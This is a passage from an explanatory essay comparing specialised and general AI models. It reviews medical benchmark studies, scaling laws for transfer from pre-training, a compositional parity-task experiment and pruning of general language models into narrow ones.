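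These rankings don't separate the effect of breadth from the effects of size and age, because most of the specialised models are small and build on older general ones. A hospital can use the rankings to judge what to expect from the models on offer, but they don't show how well a specialised medical model would do if a developer spent as much on it as on a leading general model.

### Where specialised systems win

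Small tuned models beat much larger general ones on some tests. Warner and colleagues found that Baichuan M2, with 32 billion connections, outperformed general models several times its size. In *From Small to Large*, MedGemma 27B beat Llama 4 and Mistral Large 3, although four general models scored higher. MedGemma also averaged 78.5% on *PsychiatryBench* (2025), close to the 80.2% of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of Google's leading models. MedGemma did best at classification and recall, while the general models did better at multi-step reasoning.

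The most striking recent win belongs to OpenEvidence, a tool that answers doctors' questions and cites medical sources. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, asked 149 practising physicians to compare pairs of answers in their own specialties without knowing which system had written them. The study scored each system by its win difference:

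win difference = (wins − losses) / comparisons

A system's win difference is the percentage of all comparisons it wins minus the percentage it loses. On accuracy, OpenEvidence had a win difference of 24.7%, compared with −1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, −2.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and −21.1% for GPT-5.5. OpenEvidence also led on usefulness, sources, completeness and how easily a doctor could verify the answer.

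OpenEvidence had some advantage because the 620 questions came from its own users and the company sent out the surveys. Its lead in accuracy shrank to 14.1% on questions from a public benchmark but was still significant. Brevity may have lowered GPT-5.5's ratings, since its answer was the shorter one in 83% of its comparisons and physicians tended to rate longer answers as more accurate.

Feng and colleagues credit the result to engineering and customisation for a particular group of users, which are different from narrow training. A company can add a medical library, a search system and a suitable answer format to a broad language model, and the product will serve doctors better than the model alone. Such a product would be further evidence for general reasoners with narrow tools, as in laboratory research.

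Other expert comparisons disagree with each other. In *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care*, clinicians at several centres rated ChatGPT-5 Thinking above both OpenEvidence and Prof. Valmed, a certified medical tool. In *GastroGPT*, experts rated a model customised for gastroenterology above general models, giving it 8.1 out of 10, compared with 7.0 for Claude, 5.7 for Google's Bard and 5.2 for GPT-4. That test used only ten simulated cases, and the general models in it are now several generations old.

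The results outside medicine are also mixed. In chemistry, *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) started with Qwen3-8B and trained a specialist on questions and answers alone. The specialist then generated step-by-step reasoning, and a second copy of the original model learned from it. Both models improved greatly on the chemistry tasks they were trained for. According to the paper, this method uses parameters much more efficiently than switching to a larger general model.

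In astronomy, by contrast, *Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models* (Lama, Das and colleagues, 2026) found that strong general models gave the most correct answers. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) tests how well models interpret images of experimental evidence in context. Four models specialised for science averaged 25.0%, and 24 general models averaged 37.3%. The best specialist the study discusses has 397 billion connections but reached only 29.0%, so small size does not fully explain the specialists' lower scores.

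All these specialist systems are language models that were first trained on general data. Specialised training still has its clearest advantage in protein structure prediction, where dedicated predictors are far ahead of general models. Those predictors work on sequences and coordinates, which ordinary text describes very poorly. A medical model works mostly with words, so it has less to gain from training without general data.

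### How much data broad training saves

Broad training can replace a large amount of specialised data, and Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured how much. They trained language models of many sizes to predict code in the programming language Python. Some models learned from Python alone, and others first learned from 24 billion characters of ordinary text. For each pre-trained model, the researchers worked out how much extra Python a model of the same size would have needed to do equally well from scratch. They called this amount the effective data transferred:

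*D*_T = *k* × *D*_F^α × *N*^β

*D*_F is the amount of Python used in fine-tuning, in characters, and *N* is roughly the number of adjustable connections. For transfer from text to Python, the experiments gave *k* = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38. A model with 40 million connections and 300,000 characters of Python, about as much text as a short novel, would therefore gain

19,000 × 300,000^0.18 × 40,000,000^0.38 ≈ 142 million characters

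which is about 475 times the Python it actually had. The researchers' own graph shows a saving of roughly 1,000 times at this point, so the formula is only a rough guide.

Pre-training adds most, relative to the specialised data, when that data is scarce. With ten times as much Python, the multiplier in the example falls from 475 to about 72. With the original amount of Python and a model ten times larger, it rises to about 1,140. Pre-training on related material helps more. When half of the pre-training data was in other programming languages, the fitted constants give a multiplier of about 1,800 for the original example. Some of the benefit of broad data therefore depends on how much of it is similar to the specialised data.

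For a chemist with a few thousand good examples of some reaction, savings on this scale could decide which kind of training is practical. But the law holds only while specialised data is scarce. Hernandez and colleagues found that very small models given more than 100 million characters of Python did better when trained from scratch than when pre-trained first. They attributed this to what they called ossification, in which pre-training can leave a network's connections in a state from which it adapts badly. They did not test whether large models have the same problem.

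This pattern fits the earlier cases fairly well. Weather forecasting has decades of records and protein structure has a large archive of the right kind of data, so broad text adds little. Surgery has very few usable recordings, and the robots' results there were mixed. But the experiment measured transfer only between text and Python, so its constants can't be assumed to hold for protein structure or surgery.

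Later work has made the picture less simple. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, fine-tuned one model on five kinds of data, using copies saved at different stages of its pre-training. He fitted a different formula, in which *L* is the model's prediction error:

*L* = (*A* × *p*^−α + *G*) × *f*^−β + *E*

Here *p* is the amount of pre-training and *f* the amount of fine-tuning data, and α and β are new constants. *E* is the error that no amount of data can remove. The important term is *G*, the transfer gap. As pre-training grows without limit, *A* × *p*^−α shrinks to zero but *G* remains, and only more fine-tuning data can reduce its effect.

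The gap was 0.17 for new mathematics papers and 2.57 for an encyclopedia of an invented world. With unlimited pre-training and *f* = 1,000, more data could still reduce the error by about 0.11 for the mathematics papers and 1.10 for the encyclopedia. Broad training teaches a model a great deal about mathematical writing, but not the facts of a newly invented world, such as who was king. Each science also contains facts of this kind, such as the measured properties of a new compound.

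Barnett also tried the genome of a house cat and was surprised to find a fairly small gap of 0.55. He suspects that the genome contained little for the model to learn, because the error that no amount of data could remove was the highest of the five. The small gap therefore doesn't prove that text prepares a model well for genetics.

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) found that longer pre-training can leave a model worse after fine-tuning, especially when the final task is unlike the original data. But *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025) found that in image tasks the amount of pre-training data mattered most, followed by model size, while the amount of fine-tuning data mattered comparatively little. *Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning* (2026) proves, for a much simpler kind of model, that under some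 conditions pre-training followed by fine-tuning beats training on either kind of data alone. Researchers would have to measure whether a given science meets such conditions.

### Skills that build on other skills

Besides saving data, broad training might help networks learn tasks they would not otherwise learn. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, constructed a task that networks learned only when they also trained on other tasks.

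The task uses strings of 0s and 1s. The network has to determine whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd or even, without being given those positions. Each of the four simple tasks uses a different four of the 64 positions, and the combined task uses all 16 of these. Extra digits at the start of the string indicate which task to perform.

The combined task is easy for a network that can already do the simple ones. Suppose the four groups of digits are 1011, 0110, 1000 and 1111. They contain three, two, one and four 1s, so the simple answers are odd, even, odd and even. Two odd answers make the total even, which matches the actual count of ten 1s.

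Learning the combined task directly is extremely hard. There are about 635,000 ways to choose four positions out of 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. A network that has found 15 of the 16 positions still does no better than guessing, so gradient descent, which works by small improvements, has almost none to follow.

Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on all five tasks and 40 on the combined task alone. Of the networks trained on all five, 27 learned the combined task, usually within 200 million examples. None of the networks trained on the combined task alone had learned it after 2 billion. Both groups trained on the same number of combined-task examples in each round, so the difference in results came from the simple tasks.

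If chemistry resembles this task, a network trained only on finished chemical research might never learn chemistry, while one that had also learned arithmetic, reading and everyday cause and effect could. That would give Bensinger's forecast a mechanism that does not depend on evolution. But Michaud and colleagues call their task fairly contrived and point out that self-driving cars don't need to train on a broad collection of text.

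Another reason for caution is that the extra tasks in the experiment were exactly the components of the hard task. A developer could perhaps get the same benefit by training a chemistry system on simple chemistry and then on harder chemistry, without any geology. The experiment supports teaching a network the parts of a skill before the whole, but it supports general reasoners only if the parts of chemical research are mostly skills that other fields share.

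A team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, looked at scientific skills more directly in 2023. It surveyed AI models for science and asked GPT-4 to design studies, for example on what drives antibiotic resistance. GPT-4's first designs for one problem were very impractical, but they improved greatly when the team told it to propose alternatives, criticise them and choose. In other experiments, GPT-4 played an agent that had to solve a puzzle, and it did better when it organised its observations in writing. The team could not identify any general part of empirical research at which language models predictably failed.

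One member of the team, speaking personally, later said that the work had made autonomous science look more like general problem-solving. If so, a strong general model might be a likelier source of the necessary abilities than a model built only for science. The member still thought science was special, because a new finding can discredit much of what a model learned earlier. The team did not measure how far scientific ability and general problem-solving overlap, so this is an informed opinion.

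### Narrow models made from general ones

If some narrow skills need broad training, developers can still train a network broadly first and then remove the unwanted parts, a method called pruning. Michaud and colleagues tested this too, using Llama-3.2-1B, a small general language model, with predicting Python code as the narrow task. They estimated how much each part of the network contributed to that task, deleted the parts that contributed least, and trained what remained on more Python.

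The researchers compared pruning with training a small network on Python from scratch and with distillation, which trains a small network to imitate the predictions of a larger general model. For a given size and amount of new data, the pruned networks predicted Python substantially better than networks made by either of the other methods. The result was similar when the researchers wanted to keep only the ability of a handwritten-digit network to recognise even numbers.

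The comparison leaves out the cost of training the general model. That is reasonable when someone has already built one, as in the earlier cost calculation. If nobody had built Llama, the cost of its broad training would have to be included in the cost of the pruned network. Michaud and colleagues also describe their findings about language models as tentative. They did not scale the training settings in these experiments, and they think each model probably performed below its best.

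Deleting parts of the network at random worked about as well as deleting the least useful ones, once the network had trained a little more. The ability to predict Python was evidently spread across the network rather than stored in one region. The odd-or-even networks had the same problem. After the researchers cut one down to a single combined task, a little training could often partly restore a second combined task they had meant to remove. Adding a penalty on large connections during training solved this problem in those small networks. The researchers did not check what the pruned Llama could still do besides Python, so nobody knows whether pruning made it narrow or only made it smaller.

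Specialised models usually start from general ones, as MedGemma started from Gemma, and this affects which kind is built first. Suppose a general reasoner becomes able to do all of chemistry, and a company then reduces it to a cheap model that can only do chemistry. That narrow system would exist, as Bensinger thought possible, but it would have been built after the general one.

The first system to do the whole science could also be narrow. A general model might fall slightly short of a productive chemist, and further training in chemistry might close the gap while ruining its abilities elsewhere. Bensinger's forecast would then be wrong as he stated it, even though building the narrow system required a general reasoner. The medical results make this less likely but don't exclude it, since tuning helped small models more consistently than large ones, and a model close to a chemist's level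 would probably be large.

Whether anyone could make such a specialist depends on what general ability consists of, which Michaud and colleagues leave open. If a general model is a large collection of separate skills, developers should be able to extract the ones chemistry needs. If its ability comes from a single, general method of reasoning, an equally strong narrow system could be much harder to make, because whatever makes it good at chemistry would also make it good at geology.
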